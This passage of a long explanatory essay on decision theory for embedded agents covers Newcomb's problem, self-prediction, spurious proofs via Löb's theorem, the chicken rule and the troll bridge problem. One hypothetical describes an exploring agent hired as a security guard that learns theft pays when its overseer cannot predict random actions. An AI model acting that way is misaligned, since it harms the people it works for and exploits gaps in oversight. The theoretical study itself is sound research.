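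Neal accepts only causal links between a choice and its payoff, and concludes that the right choice depends on how the predictor works. In one of Neal's examples, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The predictor is right 80% of the time, perhaps by using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. Someone who compared only average winnings would take one box, as they would with any predictor right more than 50.05% of the time. Neal takes both, because none of the many possible links between bowling scores and the choice of boxes gives your choice any influence over the money.

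A predictor might instead simulate your thoughts in detail. Neal assumes that such a simulation would be conscious and could not tell itself apart from you, so you can't be sure that you aren't the simulation. If you are, taking one box causes the real participant to find a million dollars. If you think you're equally likely to be either, taking one box brings an expected gain of $500,000 at an expected cost of $500. The same reasoning seems to apply to Drescher's transparent boxes, since the million you see might be simulated.

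Neal's reasoning therefore supports Drescher's advice about his own predictor without introducing a new relation, but only if the simulated person cares about money that somebody else will receive. The reasoning does not extend to the raised hand, because nobody was simulating Drescher a billion years ago.

### The missing theory

At the end of his 2009 talk, Drescher said that a fully convincing case would need a convincing theory of the "would be if" relation, and that he had only described some answers such a theory would arguably have to give. Besides the hand and the boxes, these included cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma with someone who reasons as you do. People who take both boxes would expect the right theory to give different answers, so these cases can't help much in choosing between theories. Everyone agrees about the fruit and the cliff, but cutting wires, as McCarthy and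 Hayes do, already gives the right answer there.

He told the audience that *Good and Real* sketches "what could be seen as a modified evidentialist theory". Evidential decision theory values an action by the outcomes you would expect if you learned that you were taking it, which favours one box when the large box is opaque. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that it favours both boxes when they are transparent, because once you have seen the million, learning that you also took the thousand is good news. Drescher's modification must therefore make an agent set aside some of what it has observed. It must also stop a program that is unsure how it was built from taking the five just because doing so would be evidence that the first sponsor will pay.

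Drescher hoped that Yudkowsky and others were converging on something more rigorous. Eight years later, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed their own theory and said its main drawback compared with causal decision theory was the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning.

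## Choosing before knowing what one will choose

A program that supposes a calculation has a different result is supposing something impossible, but it may not know that yet. At step 2, the money program has not worked out that it will take the ten, so supposing that it takes the five contradicts nothing it has worked out so far. On this proposal, an option is open to an agent as long as the agent doesn't know whether it will take that option.

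In *A Deliberative Account of Causation*, Fernandes (2016) argues that an agent can treat an action as available only if her beliefs leave open that she will decide on it. She must also be practically certain that it will happen if she decides on it, and must think that it might not happen if she doesn't. Nobody can decide that the sun will rise tomorrow, because they expect it to rise whatever they decide. In a case from van Inwagen, a man in a room with two doors believes that one is locked but doesn't know which. He cannot sensibly deliberate about which door to open, because he isn't sure that either decision would succeed. Fernandes can explain this from the man's beliefs alone, without asking which futures determinism allows.

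On Fernandes's definition, beliefs rule something out if they logically imply that it is false. This is too strict for a program that knows its own code and input, because "I will take the ten" follows from those before the program has worked anything out. It would be better to say that the five stays open until the program has drawn the conclusion. Standard probability theory cannot represent this kind of ignorance because, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, it gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own code would already be certain of its action. A real program has to work through the steps, and it can be ignorant of its action until it finishes, unless there is a quicker way to find out.

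### A program that does the opposite

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box with a green light and a red light. If someone feeds it the prediction that it will flash green, it flashes red, and the other way round. The same device is easy to write as a program that receives a prediction $p$, either 0 or 1, and returns

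$$R(p) = 1 - p.$$

This program is deterministic and very simple, but no prediction shown to it can be correct. A correct prediction $p$ would have to satisfy $p = 1 - p$, and neither 0 nor 1 does.

No method can correctly predict which bill every program will take, because a program could use the method on itself and then take the other bill, much as Lloyd's contrary program did. So a decider cannot, in general, find out what it will do before it has finished deciding.

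Lloyd was interested in how long predictions take, but Ismael thinks computing time is irrelevant. However quickly people could simulate their own decisions, they could treat the result as one more piece of information and do something else.

Extra knowledge doesn't help the predictor either. *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) describes a hypothetical predictor that prints 0 whenever it cannot find a correct answer. Everyone, including the predictor, can then work out that the contrary program will return 1. But the predictor still cannot correctly print 1, because the program would then return 0.

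Ismael concludes that a deterministic world need not contain anything that could predict everything that happens in it. People in such a world can defy any prediction revealed to them. She thinks this ability is a good explanation of why we believe we are free, and that it captures the sense in which we are free.

Some predictions make themselves true. If someone asks a machine what answer is about to appear on its screen, whatever it displays will be correct. Evidence doesn't limit which answer it can give, so it can display the one with the best effects. Ismael compares a decision to such an answer, since whatever you decide to do, it will be true that you decided to do it. This explains well why evidence about your choice doesn't have to settle it, but you still have to work out which decision would have the best effects.

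### What an outsider can still predict

The contrary program defeats only the predictions it receives. An observer who sees the program receive a 0 and secretly writes down "1" will be right every time. Rummens and Cuypers accept that an observer outside a deterministic world could in principle predict all of it, and deny only that a part of the world could always do so. The benefactor in Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem can therefore predict a deterministic program perfectly, provided the program doesn't see the prediction first.

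Nor does the argument show that every decider must be ignorant of its choice. A program that hears a prediction about which bill it will take can respond in four ways:

| Program | If told "five" | If told "ten" | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the five | Takes the five | Takes the five | "Five" |
| Always takes the ten | Takes the ten | Takes the ten | "Ten" |
| Does as predicted | Takes the five | Takes the ten | Both |
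| Does the opposite | Takes the ten | Takes the five | Neither |

Demski and Garrabrant observe that if a program does whatever it is told it will do, a predictor can control it by choosing which prediction to announce. The money program always takes the ten, so anyone can tell it "you will take the ten" and be right. After this announcement, the five is still on the table and the program still has to compare the bills. This counts against the view that an option is open only to an agent that doesn't know its choice, because on that view the announcement would remove the five from the program's options.

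### Predicting a choice while making it

Some philosophers think that an agent who knows what it will do no longer has anything to decide. *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) goes further and argues that agents who are deciding should not even assign probabilities to their own options. One of Levi's arguments involves a bet. Suppose someone offers the money program a ticket that pays a dollar if the program takes the ten.

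1. If the ticket costs 99 cents, the program can buy it, take the ten and end up with $10.01. It should be willing to pay any price up to a dollar.
2. Someone who would pay up to a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar is normally certain of winning. So if bets measure probabilities, the program is already certain that it will take the ten.
3. Taking the five is then no longer a possibility for the program, and the rule "take the larger amount" has nothing left to rule out.

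Levi wants rules of choice to rule something out at least sometimes, so he rejects the probabilities. He thinks they are useless to someone who is deciding, though not incoherent.

Wlodek Rabinowicz criticised this argument in *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* (2002). Levi reports him as objecting that an agent with any doubt about whether it would take the ten might be wary of the bet. Levi replied that buying the ticket and taking the ten is a single option under the agent's control, so the agent can have no such doubt. But then the price reflects what the agent prefers rather than what it expected to do before it considered the bet. Levi accepts that the price doesn't measure a degree of belief in this case, and infers that there is no useful belief to measure. James Joyce, in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002), instead blames Levi's model of how to measure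 beliefs.

The main critic of Levi's view is Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. He points out that agents can be certain that they will choose rationally without being certain what they will choose, because they may still be working out which option is best. The money program could be certain from the start that it will take the more valuable bill without yet knowing which bill that is. Hájek also imagines someone choosing between jobs at two universities when one dean suddenly raises the salary offer by $10,000. It seems natural for that person to think they are now more likely to accept that job, even though they are still deciding.

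Such probabilities can also be useful. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms in which an agent starts with probabilities for its own actions and works out which action looks best. It then raises the probability of that action and calculates again. If the agent's choice is correlated with something else, such as somebody's prediction, each shift also gives the agent new evidence about that. Levi's argument doesn't show that this evidence is worthless.

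Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, goes further and argues that people can be certain what they will do and still have to decide to do it. In her "happy cases", you correctly predict that you will do what you have good reason to do. For example, you and your best friend may both be certain that you will accept a job, and for the same reasons, because you both know what you care about. An opponent could reply that you are certain only because you have already decided, so Hieronymi adds a case in which a friend confidently tells you that you will adopt a child. You trust your friend and believe the prediction, but you haven't decided, and you don't yet see the reasons in the way your friend expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you don't need to forget the prediction, and may well become more confident in it.

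Hieronymi distinguishes being certain of an outcome from thinking that your decisions can't affect it. A genetic condition might have a 30% chance of becoming a terminal illness whatever you do, so the outcome is uncertain but you have nothing to decide. It is certain that you will accept the job, but only because you will decide to. If she is right, ignorance is neither necessary nor sufficient for an option to be open, and what matters is whether the outcome depends on the decision. This also fits the money program, which will take the ten only because it will compare the bills.

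She adds that people needn't imagine the alternative in any detail, just as someone working out whether two times two is four needn't imagine it being anything else. That may be true of a parent deciding whether to reassure a child, but the money program can't skip the alternative, because it chooses by comparing two figures, one of which is for taking the five.

### A rescue that nobody carries out

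An agent that correctly predicts its own action can still put the prediction to bad use. Thomason (2016), in *The Little Nell Problem*, discusses a story that the computer scientist Drew McDermott published in 1982. A villain has tied Little Nell to a railway track, and a train is coming. Dudley Doright reasons like this:

1. He has time to reach Nell and untie her, so he plans to do it.
2. He carries out his plans reliably, so he now believes that Nell will be rescued.
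3. There is no point in planning to bring about something that will happen anyway.
4. So he drops the plan, and the train hits Nell.

Dudley can't simply give up the rule in step 3. Someone who plans to buy beer and then learns that a friend is bringing some should drop the plan. Cohen and Levesque propose that a planner keep its goal until it achieves the goal or finds that it can't. This saves Nell, but Thomason objects that it makes the planner too stubborn in other cases.

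Thomason's own rule is to drop a plan if the goal would come about even if you acted on no plan to achieve it. The rule requires more than Nell being safe if Dudley abandoned this particular plan, because he might have two routes to the track and just take the second if he abandoned the first. To apply the rule, Dudley can look at what he was going to do that morning: make breakfast, eat it, wash the dishes and read a novel. Nell would die if he did those things, so he should keep the plan.

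Dudley's confidence in the rescue was harmless until he treated it as an answer to the question of what would happen if he stayed at home. He needed to answer that question even though he was sure he wouldn't stay. The answer is a decision counterfactual about an action he would not take, and he could not get it from knowledge of what he would do.

### What uncertainty is worth

An agent that is unsure what it will do can at least apply evidential decision theory, the rule that Drescher wanted to modify. It gives an action $a$ the value

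$$V(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o), \qquad P(o \mid a) = \frac{P(o \land a)}{P(a)}.$$

Here $U(o)$ measures how much the agent wants outcome $o$, and $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of that outcome given that the agent takes action $a$.

Suppose the money program thinks there is a 30% chance that it will take the five, and is certain that it would then have five dollars. The probability that it takes the five and has five dollars is 0.3, so

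$$V(\text{five}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3} \times 5 = 5.$$

The 0.3 cancels, as 0.1 or 0.9 would have. In a passage quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019), Joyce says the probabilities of actions "wash out" in this way. Agents who follow the formula therefore cannot treat "I will probably do this" as a reason for doing it.

Zero doesn't cancel. This is why a program that is certain to take the ten has to divide by zero when it considers the five. Both probabilities in the ratio are then 0, which gives

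$$P(\$5 \mid \text{five}) = \frac{0}{0},$$

which has no value. Hájek has long argued that this ratio is the wrong definition of conditional probability. The probability of something given itself should be 1, for example, even in cases where the ratio is undefined. We could follow him and give the program a conditional probability directly, without dividing. But then we would have to tell it that taking the five leads to five dollars, which is what it was supposed to work out.

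Being uncertain about its own choice lets the program avoid dividing by zero, but doesn't determine which outcomes it should expect. If it gives taking the five a probability of 0.3, it could assign all of that to "I take the five and have a thousand dollars". It would then value taking the five at a thousand dollars without breaking any law of probability.

### Taking the ten only when something has gone wrong

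An absurd belief about an action the agent doesn't take is sometimes harmless. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone who is sure to take the ten and concludes that they would take the five only if they were blind, but still takes the ten. The danger is that an agent will believe something equally absurd about the better action.

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe an agent that is almost certain to take a worse action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays hit it. We can put numbers on this with the two bills. Suppose a machine takes the five unless a cosmic ray scrambles its circuits, in which case it takes the ten. The chance of a ray is one in a million, and repairing the damage costs $20. The machine knows all this. Every case in which it takes the ten is a case in which a ray has hit it, so

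$$P(\text{ray} \mid \text{ten}) = \frac{0.000001}{0.000001} = 1,$$

$$V(\text{ten}) = 10 - 20 = -10, \qquad V(\text{five}) = 5.$$

The machine takes the five. Learning that it had taken the ten would be evidence that its circuits were damaged, so the formula counts the cost of the repair against the ten, even though taking the ten would not have caused the damage. Making the ray rarer doesn't help, because its probability cancels too. The machine won't discover its mistake by checking its beliefs either. Because this calculation leads it to take the five, it remains true that it would take the ten only if a ray hit it.

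More uncertainty helps only if it is of the right kind. Let $r$ be the chance that a ray makes the machine take the ten, and $q$ the chance that it takes the ten undamaged. Then

$$V(\text{ten}) = 10 - 20 \times \frac{r}{q+r}.$$

This is greater than 5 only if $q$ is more than three times $r$. If $q$ is nine times $r$, the machine chooses correctly but still misvalues the ten at eight dollars. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the real problem is the conditional probability, not the zero. It includes information about what might cause the agent to take the action, which is irrelevant to what the action would bring about.

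In their other example, which involves no damage, a trading program assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the program perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then explains the arrangement and demands $100 million in only two cases: there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. When the demand arrives, paying is therefore evidence that there is no scandal, and refusing is evidence that there is one. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. Averaged over the cases with and without a scandal, a program that pays loses about $100.2 million, while one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

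### Trying the other action at random

A program could instead find out what each action is worth by sometimes taking it. In what Demski and Garrabrant call epsilon-exploration, the agent takes each action with at least some small probability. Suppose the machine with the cosmic rays picks a bill at random 1% of the time. It will then take the ten while undamaged at least 0.5% of the time, 5,000 times as often as a ray makes it take the ten. Under evidential decision theory, the ten is now worth about $9.996, so the machine takes it.

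The agent must sometimes actually explore. A reader of Demski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018) suggested giving the agent only infinitesimal uncertainty about its action, but Garrabrant replied that this uncertainty would be unjustified if the agent never acted on it. He added that a private source of random numbers, which affects nothing else in the world, in effect gives the agent a causal counterfactual. The method works for the two bills because the random number changes only which bill the machine takes, so it does the same job as cutting the wire to the gripper.

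An agent that really explores, by trying every action, will eventually do something it can't undo, such as switching itself off. It must also be unable to predict when it is about to explore, or it could treat those occasions as a special case and learn nothing from them about its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rule that makes an agent take a different action if it is too sure which one it will take.

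Even then, exploration can give the wrong answer when somebody else can predict the agent. Demski and Garrabrant describe an exploring agent that applies for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its code. The interviewer may be unable to foresee a theft that depends on a random number, or may see no point in punishing a single theft. The agent's experience would then suggest that stealing is worthwhile. But if it began to steal routinely, the interviewer would see this in the code and hire somebody else. The agent's mistake would be to apply a correct estimate of the value of unpredictable theft to predictable theft.

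## Working out consequences by proof

A planning program gets the consequences of its actions from a map that someone else made. In 2010 the programmer Vladimir Slepnev proposed that a program could derive them from the source code of its world, even though that code includes the program's own. His post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* describes a deterministic world containing a deterministic agent. The world is a program that takes no input, runs the agent at some point, and returns a number, which is how much the agent ends up with. The agent can read all of the world's code and its own.

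This puts the agent in Emmy's position, not Alexei's. *Controlling Constant Programs*, a post from the same year that credits the model to Slepnev, says that such an agent controls a program with no parameters.

Write $A$ for the number the agent returns and $U$ for the number the world returns. The agent does the following:

1. Search all proofs up to some maximum length for statements of the form "if $A = a$, then $U = u$".
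2. Pick the proved statement with the largest $u$.
3. Return the $a$ in that statement.

### An implication that comes true

Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. The agent returns 1 to take only the large box and 2 to take both. The world program consults the agent once to fill the large box and again to pay out:

- Put nothing in the large box if $A = 2$, and otherwise put in $1,000,000.
- Pay out whatever is in the large box, plus $1,000 if $A = 2$.

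The agent proves that if $A = 2$, the large box is empty and the payout is $1,000, and that if $A = 1$, the payout is $1,000,000. Both proofs are short, and neither requires the agent to look at its own code. The agent compares the payouts, returns 1 and gets the million.

In these proofs, "if P, then Q" is the logician's conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. It is therefore true whenever P is false. The agent returns 1, so "if $A = 2$, then $U$ is a billion" is true. This raises the question of why the agent doesn't prove this statement and take both boxes in the hope of a billion dollars.

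Slepnev explains that the agent makes the statement it acts on come true. Suppose it proved that returning 2 yields a billion. It would then return 2, so the "if" clause would be true and $U$ would have to be a billion. But the world program pays $1,000 to an agent that returns 2. The agent would therefore have derived a falsehood from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Hardly anyone doubts that those axioms are sound, so the agent never finds such a proof.

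A reader explained why the agent also cannot prove too low a payoff for the rejected action if its search is long enough. Two different payoffs for taking both boxes would contradict each other, so the agent could prove that it doesn't take both. From that it could prove any payoff for taking both, including two million. It would then take both boxes, which contradicts its proof that it wouldn't.

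Slepnev concluded that he had started with deterministic programs and ended up with "a workable concept of 'could'". The agent inspects a world it has never seen, considers returning different numbers and picks the best. Although it has perfect knowledge of its own code and unlimited computing time, it never discovers that the other choices are contradictory. Slepnev agreed with Yudkowsky's account of free will and accepted that the post could be seen as a formal version of it, in which nobody has to specify beforehand where each choice leads.

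Slepnev admitted that the method is hopelessly slow. Another reader asked what it adds to a much simpler one, in which the programmer replaces every call to the agent with a fixed number, runs the world with each possible number, and keeps the one that gives the best result. Slepnev answered that it adds little if the calls are easy to find. But the world may also contain a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same number as the agent. The search for proofs can account for this second program, whereas replacing the visible calls would leave it unchanged.

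### The rejected action

The first commenter on Slepnev's post raised a problem about the action the agent rejects. Suppose the agent proves that returning 1 yields 5 and that returning 2 yields 1,000. It returns 2, and the argument above guarantees that it gets 1,000, but not that it *would have* got 5 by returning 1. According to the commenter, this last claim has no clear meaning beyond the fact that the search found a certain theorem.

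The commenter thought the agent would still choose well, but described a related agent that wouldn't. This second agent estimates the probability of each "if" statement instead of looking for proofs. It gets 1,000 for returning 1 and 5 for returning anything else. Suppose its estimator assigns 99% probability to both "if $A = 1$, then $U = 1$" and "if $A = 2$, then $U = 5$". The agent then returns 2 and gets 5, which is 995 less than the payoff for returning 1. Checking the estimator's accuracy would reveal no fault, because both statements are true, the first simply because $A$ is not 1.

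The objection is correct, so truth cannot make one figure for the rejected action better than another. The agent chooses well only if it can prove the sensible figure and can't prove the silly ones. That depends on what can be proved in arithmetic about a program that is itself searching for proofs.

### Löb's theorem

The logician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. Write $\Box P$ for "P is provable". We would expect that if P is provable, then P is true, and for arithmetic this does hold. But arithmetic cannot prove it about itself in general. By Löb's theorem, if arithmetic can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can already prove P:

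$$\Box(\Box P \rightarrow P) \rightarrow \Box P.$$

If P is a contradiction, "$\Box P \rightarrow P$" means that arithmetic is consistent. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that a consistent arithmetic therefore cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

By Löb's theorem, some statements are provable because a proof would make them true. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of FairBot, a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, if there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the proof would make its conclusion true. Löb's theorem implies that such a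 proof exists. A version with a limit on proof length also cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough. Researchers have since formalised games of this kind in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

### How a program proves that it should take the five

The same reasoning can make a program choose the smaller bill. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, the world returns 10 if the agent returns 10, and 5 if the agent returns 5. The agent works like this:

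- Spend a long time looking for a proof of any statement of the form "if $A = 5$, then $U = x$; and if $A = 10$, then $U = y$", where $x$ and $y$ are each 0, 5 or 10.
- On finding such a proof with $x$ greater than $y$, return 5.
- Otherwise, return 10.

This looks safe. The five isn't worth more than the ten, so we would expect the agent to find no such proof and take the ten by default. In fact, if it searches for long enough, it always takes the five. Let P be the statement

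$$(A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5) \land (A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0).$$

The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then the agent finds a proof of P, or of another statement in which $x$ is greater than $y$. Either way, it returns 5.
3. The world then returns 5. So $A = 5$ and $U = 5$, and the first half of P is true.
4. The agent has not returned 10. So "$A = 10$" is false, and the second half of P is true because its "if" clause is false.
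5. Both halves are true, so P is true. Lines 1 to 4 rely only on the code of the two programs, which arithmetic can describe. Arithmetic can therefore prove that if P is provable, then P is true.
6. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
7. So the agent does find a proof, and it returns 5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, meaning a valid proof that an action has a bad result, whose conclusion is true only because the agent doesn't take that action. Everything the program concludes here is true, whereas in LessWrong's informal version of the problem it concludes that five dollars is more than ten. Checking the proof again would not help, because every line is correct. It is true that if the agent returns 10, it gets nothing, and also true that if the agent returns 10, it gets ten dollars.

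Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making the ten the default and the five the response to a proof. A more balanced agent would look for proofs about what each action yields and take the better action, but its choice would then depend on which proofs it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten in this world, where the sensible proofs are very short. But somebody could rewrite the world as a long, convoluted program that provably does the same thing. A sensible proof would then have to work through the added complexity, while a spurious one could bypass it and still be short, so the agent could find the spurious proof first. Making the agent only 95% sure that it faces this choice doesn't help, since the same proof can still go through for the case where it does.

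Not every proof-searching agent can carry out the derivation. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, writes out a similar one and marks the steps where the agent moves from "a proof exists" to "I will find it". To take these steps, the agent must know a good deal about the order of its own search, for instance that it would find a proof that the ten yields nothing before any proof that the ten yields something. If every agent could take these steps, the mirror-image argument would prove that the same agent takes the ten, and arithmetic would be inconsistent.

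### Looking for the best outcome first

Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that avoids the trap by searching the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, the agent goes through its actions and returns the first one that provably leads to that outcome. Its algorithm is a version of updateless decision theory (UDT), which treats a choice as settling what the agent's algorithm returns wherever it runs.

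With the two bills, the agent first looks for an action that it can prove yields ten dollars. Suppose it checks the five first. It can prove "if $A = 5$, then $U = 10$" only if it can prove that it won't take the five. But if it found a proof of that conditional, it would take the five at once, and a false statement would be provable in arithmetic. So there is no such proof. The agent then checks the ten, proves from the world's code that taking it yields ten dollars, and takes it.

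Soares and Fallenstein's general argument assumes that arithmetic is consistent. Suppose arithmetic proves that the agent won't take some action $a$. Then it also proves that $a$ leads to the best outcome, since anything follows from a false "if" clause, so the agent's search will end at the best outcome. The agent can't return $a$, because that would contradict the proof, so it must return another action that provably leads to the best outcome, and it will get that outcome. If arithmetic doesn't rule out any action in this way, every implication the agent finds is genuine.

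The two agents differ in what they do with a proof that they won't take an action. If Demski and Garrabrant's agent proves that it won't take the ten, it assigns the ten a low value and leaves it, which makes the proof true. The same proof would lead Soares and Fallenstein's agent to assign the ten a high value and take it, contradicting the proof, so no such proof can exist. Benson-Tilsen shows that, for simple agents that know their own search order, only the second design is safe. An agent that knows only its actions and the possible outcomes can be sure of choosing the best action only if, for every action, it first tries to prove the best conceivable result.

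This agent also deals well with copies of itself. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, an agent facing an exact copy can't prove that either action yields 3, because a player gets 3 only if the two act differently. It can prove that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates, even though no programmer told it where its copy was.

The algorithm does much worse when it judges another program. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a choice between High, Med and Low, which yield 3, 2 and 1, and a program that always returns Low. Suppose someone uses the algorithm to find the best action available to that program, and the algorithm considers Med before High. It is easy to prove in arithmetic that the program doesn't return Med. It follows that if the program returns Med, it gets 3, so the algorithm reports that Med is the best action. The algorithm would have acted against such a proof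 about its own action, but this program returns Low whatever is proved about it.

Slepnev warned in 2010 that an agent reasoning about another agent in this way would "fail miserably". This limits how useful the method is to compatibilists, who mostly discuss what somebody else could have done. Van Inwagen's judge is in the same position as the program that returns Low, at least for an observer who can prove that the judge keeps his hand down.

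### Defying proofs about oneself

Vladimir Nesov, who worked on these problems with Slepnev, turned the safeguard into an explicit rule. An agent that proves it won't take an action must take it immediately. Slepnev's post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) calls this playing chicken with the universe. The agent in the post has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given statement is provable. It does the following:

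1. If there is a proof that $A \neq a$ for some action $a$, return $a$.
2. Otherwise, for each action $a$, find a $u$ for which there is a proof that if $A = a$, then $U = u$. Give up if some action has none.
3. Return the action with the largest $u$.

In Newcomb's problem, it can be proved from the world's code that taking only the large box yields a million dollars. If there were also a proof that it yields $42, the two together would prove that the agent doesn't take only the large box. Step 1 would then make the agent take only the large box, so the axioms would imply something false. If the axioms are sound, then, each action has only one provable payoff, which is the one that follows from the world's code.

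The rule also blocks the derivation about the two bills. If P were provable, the agent could combine "if $A = 10$, then $U = 0$" with the easy proof that taking the ten yields ten dollars, and so prove that it won't take the ten. The rule would then make it take the ten, which would make P false. Line 5 therefore fails, and Löb's theorem no longer applies.

An agent that follows this rule is like Ismael's contrary box, except that it defies its own predictions. Someone using stronger axioms can still prove what the agent will do. Slepnev says determinism is "just out of the formal system's reach".

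Benson-Tilsen objects that the rule seems to make the agent sabotage its own self-knowledge, and doubts that an agent able to rewrite itself would keep the rule. The rule also has no straightforward version for agents that reason with probabilities. The obvious version is to take any action that has a probability of zero, but in one framework this may only raise the action's probability to an infinitesimal.

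*Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe* argues that the rule can also miss spurious proofs. Suppose an agent always pictures the number it is about to choose. From a brain scan, we might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose the five. We could also prove that if it chooses the ten, it will picture a 10. Choosing the ten then implies a contradiction, from which any payoff follows. But the same two facts also imply, in one more step, that the agent won't choose the ten. An agent with an oracle would detect this and take the ten, so the example is a problem only for agents that stop searching too early. The post also calls the rule a hack that rules out one kind of contradiction without defining how to construct a counterfactual, which is a better objection.

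### The troll under the bridge

A more serious cost appears in a problem that Sam Eisenstat analysed and Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*. An agent can cross a bridge or wade through a stream. Wading is worth 0 and crossing is worth 10, but a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which is worth −10. In the simplest version, the troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and arithmetic is inconsistent. The agent takes whichever action has the highest provable payoff, and it is of the kind that avoids spurious proofs about the two bills. It reasons as follows:

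1. Suppose I cross.
2. Suppose also that there is a proof that crossing yields −10.
3. My code lets me cross only if I have proved that crossing yields 10 or 0. I would then have proved two different payoffs for something I actually do, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and crossing does yield −10.
5. So if there is a proof that crossing yields −10, it really does. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof.

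The agent wades. Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, but not to its decision to wade, because an agent that acts only on proofs could never prove its own logic consistent and so could never prove the bridge safe.

The agent also makes the wrong decision in the version with probabilities. There, the agent crosses if it gives crossing a probability of zero, and the troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses for that reason. By a similar proof, the agent becomes certain that crossing leads to an explosion. It will refuse to cross even if an explosion would lower its utility by 0.000001 and a safe crossing would raise it by 10. Having the agent sometimes cross at random doesn't help if the troll punishes those crossings too. One kind of learning agent might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, until it finds the proof and stops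 crossing.

A reader thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that can cross only by being inconsistent shouldn't cross. Demski replied that a chess player considering a surprising move has to work out where it leads before deciding that only a lunatic would play it. Otherwise the player might avoid the move as insane when the only reason it looks insane is that the player avoids it. The machine that would take the ten only if a cosmic ray hit it makes this mistake.

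The mistake arises from how the rule keeps actions open. Suppose an agent that follows the rule is going to take the ten. It can't rule out taking the five, because it can't rule out that its axioms will prove it won't take the five, in which case the rule would make it do so. When it considers taking the five, it is therefore considering a case in which its logic has failed. This is harmless with two bills on a table, because a five-dollar bill is worth five dollars whatever made the agent pick it up, but the troll's response depends on why the agent crossed.

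Demski calls the result a catch-22. Agents without the rule fall for spurious proofs, which are much more common than trolls, but adding the rule makes them fall for the proof about the bridge.

### Later repairs

*A model of UDT without proof limits* (2012) does without the oracle. The agent searches for proofs until it has proved a payoff for every action. If the longest of these proofs has length $L$, the agent then looks for any proof shorter than $10^L$ that it won't take some action, and takes that action if it finds one. Suppose the agent found a spurious proof that the ten yields nothing. That proof would probably be at least as long as the world's code, which it has to mention. The limit of $10^L$ would then leave more than enough room to find the sensible proof as well and combine the two into a proof that the agent won't take the ten. The agent would then take the ten, contradicting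 that proof, which is impossible if the axioms are sound. So the agent never finds the spurious proof.

This works for simple problems, including Newcomb's. It would fail in a world where spurious proofs were exponentially shorter than sensible ones, although the post gives no example of such a world. It also depends on the world program's code, so two programs that return the same number could lead the agent to different choices.

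Garrabrant had conjectured, more generally, that short proofs might distinguish genuine counterfactuals from spurious ones. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample in which one action yields 5 and the other yields 10 if arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. According to Demski, the troll bridge problem was originally another argument against relying on proof length.

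*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) replaces proofs with probabilities. The policies of embedded agents may be functionally related, so if one agent did something different, the others' policies might differ too. Game theorists usually assume they would stay the same. The framework instead gives each agent a probability distribution over how the agents and their environment might depend on one another. The agent uses this to calculate how the others would respond to an action it doesn't take. It no longer needs a proof about its own output, so a spurious proof can't mislead it. But its answer is only as good as the distribution, which has to include the dependences that Slepnev's agent was meant to find by reading the code.

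### From "could" to "would"

Many compatibilists would accept that an action is open to an agent until the agent has ruled it out. Proof search makes this idea exact. An action is open if the agent's axioms don't prove that the agent won't take it. Because no action is ruled out, the agent can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, and in Newcomb's problem and the case of the two bills, the one payoff it can prove is the sensible one. This partly answers Slepnev's first commenter. Infinitely many payoff claims about the rejected action are still true, but the agent can prove only one of them.

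But an action can have a single provable payoff that is still wrong, as in the troll bridge problem. Soares and Fallenstein's agent doesn't need to work out a payoff for each action, and it takes the $10 without working out that taking the $5 would yield $5.

According to a comment on *Thoughts on Modeling Naturalized Logic Decision Theory Problems in Linear Logic*, the whole difficulty comes from using the logical "if" in place of the counterfactual one, and it is impressive that this works as often as it does. That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't settle what the counterfactual "if" should be. Benson-Tilsen mentions an alternative that gives correct payoffs in simple worlds, in which the agent proves what the world would return if it contained some other program that took the five. The agent would then be reasoning about a different program, and any copy of the agent elsewhere in the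 world would still take the ten.

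## What to hold fixed when the action is changed

When a program supposes that it takes the five, it needs a rule for what else to suppose. A program that searches for proofs supposes whatever follows logically, and almost anything can follow from an action the program won't take. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a method that uses causal relations instead.
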